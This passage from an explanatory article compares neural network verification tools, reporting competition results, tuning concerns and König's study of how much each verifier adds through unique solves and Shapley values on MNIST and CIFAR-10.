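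Tuning is a larger concern for prospective users of these tools. Teams know the benchmarks in advance and can choose different settings for each. NNV's developers, for example, select a method according to the size of the network and its input. NeuralSAT solved 78% of the instances, and its developers say it runs on every benchmark without tuning. Ladner and colleagues suggest that future competitions could aim for less tuning.

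### Whether several verifiers are better than one

In 2026, Vibecheck solved 178 of the 200 TinyImageNet instances, and no other tool solved any of the remaining 22. α,β-CROWN solved 177 of the same 178 instances, missing one counterexample. Vibecheck took at most 39 seconds on each instance it solved, against a limit of 100 seconds, which suggests that a somewhat longer limit would not have helped it solve many of the other 22.

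König found much larger differences between verifiers with default settings. The whole study covered eight verifiers and 79 networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10, with 100 images each, and used about 16 years of CPU time and one year of GPU time. To measure what each tool adds, König counted the queries that only that tool solved. These are the results of the three GPU-based tools on ReLU networks at ε = 0.012, with 2,500 queries per dataset:

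| Verifier | MNIST: solved | MNIST: solved by no other GPU tool | CIFAR-10: solved | CIFAR-10: solved by no other GPU tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,247 | 0 | 1,828 | 7 |
| MN-BaB | 2,103 | 18 | 1,639 | 20 |
| BaDNB | 1,188 | 8 | 2,332 | 250 |

This count excludes queries that more than one tool solves, so α,β-CROWN can be useful on MNIST despite its score of zero. König therefore also calculated the Shapley value, which averages what a tool adds to the collection over every order in which the tools could be added. By this measure, α,β-CROWN contributed the most on MNIST, with 42% of the total.

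The best verifier also depended on the perturbation radius ε. At ε = 0.012, Marabou solved 20 MNIST queries that none of the other four CPU-based tools solved. Over nine radii from 0.004 to 0.04, it solved 784 such queries, mostly at the larger radii. König then included the GPU-based tools, cutting their time limit to about 77 seconds to equalise the rental cost. Marabou still added more than any other tool on the MNIST networks.

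Running two tools for half the time each can solve more queries than running one for the full time. On CIFAR-10, the CPU-based tools Neurify and VeriNet solved 915 and 841 queries respectively when run alone, and 963 when they split the same total time.

Some of these differences come from software problems rather than better algorithms. Many CIFAR-10 queries failed because a tool could not read the network or stopped with an undefined error. König reports such errors for α,β-CROWN and MN-BaB. BaDNB's 250 extra queries are therefore weak evidence that its method is stronger.

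König also reanalysed the 2022 competition, for which the developers had tuned their tools. Removing either of α,β-CROWN's two GPU-based rivals would not have reduced the number of instances that the tools together solved in that competition. König attributes the contrast mainly to the competition's small number of networks, 17 compared with 79, but tuning may explain much of it too. Even so, Marabou solved 36 instances on convolutional networks in 2022 that no other tool solved, while α,β-CROWN alone solved 15.
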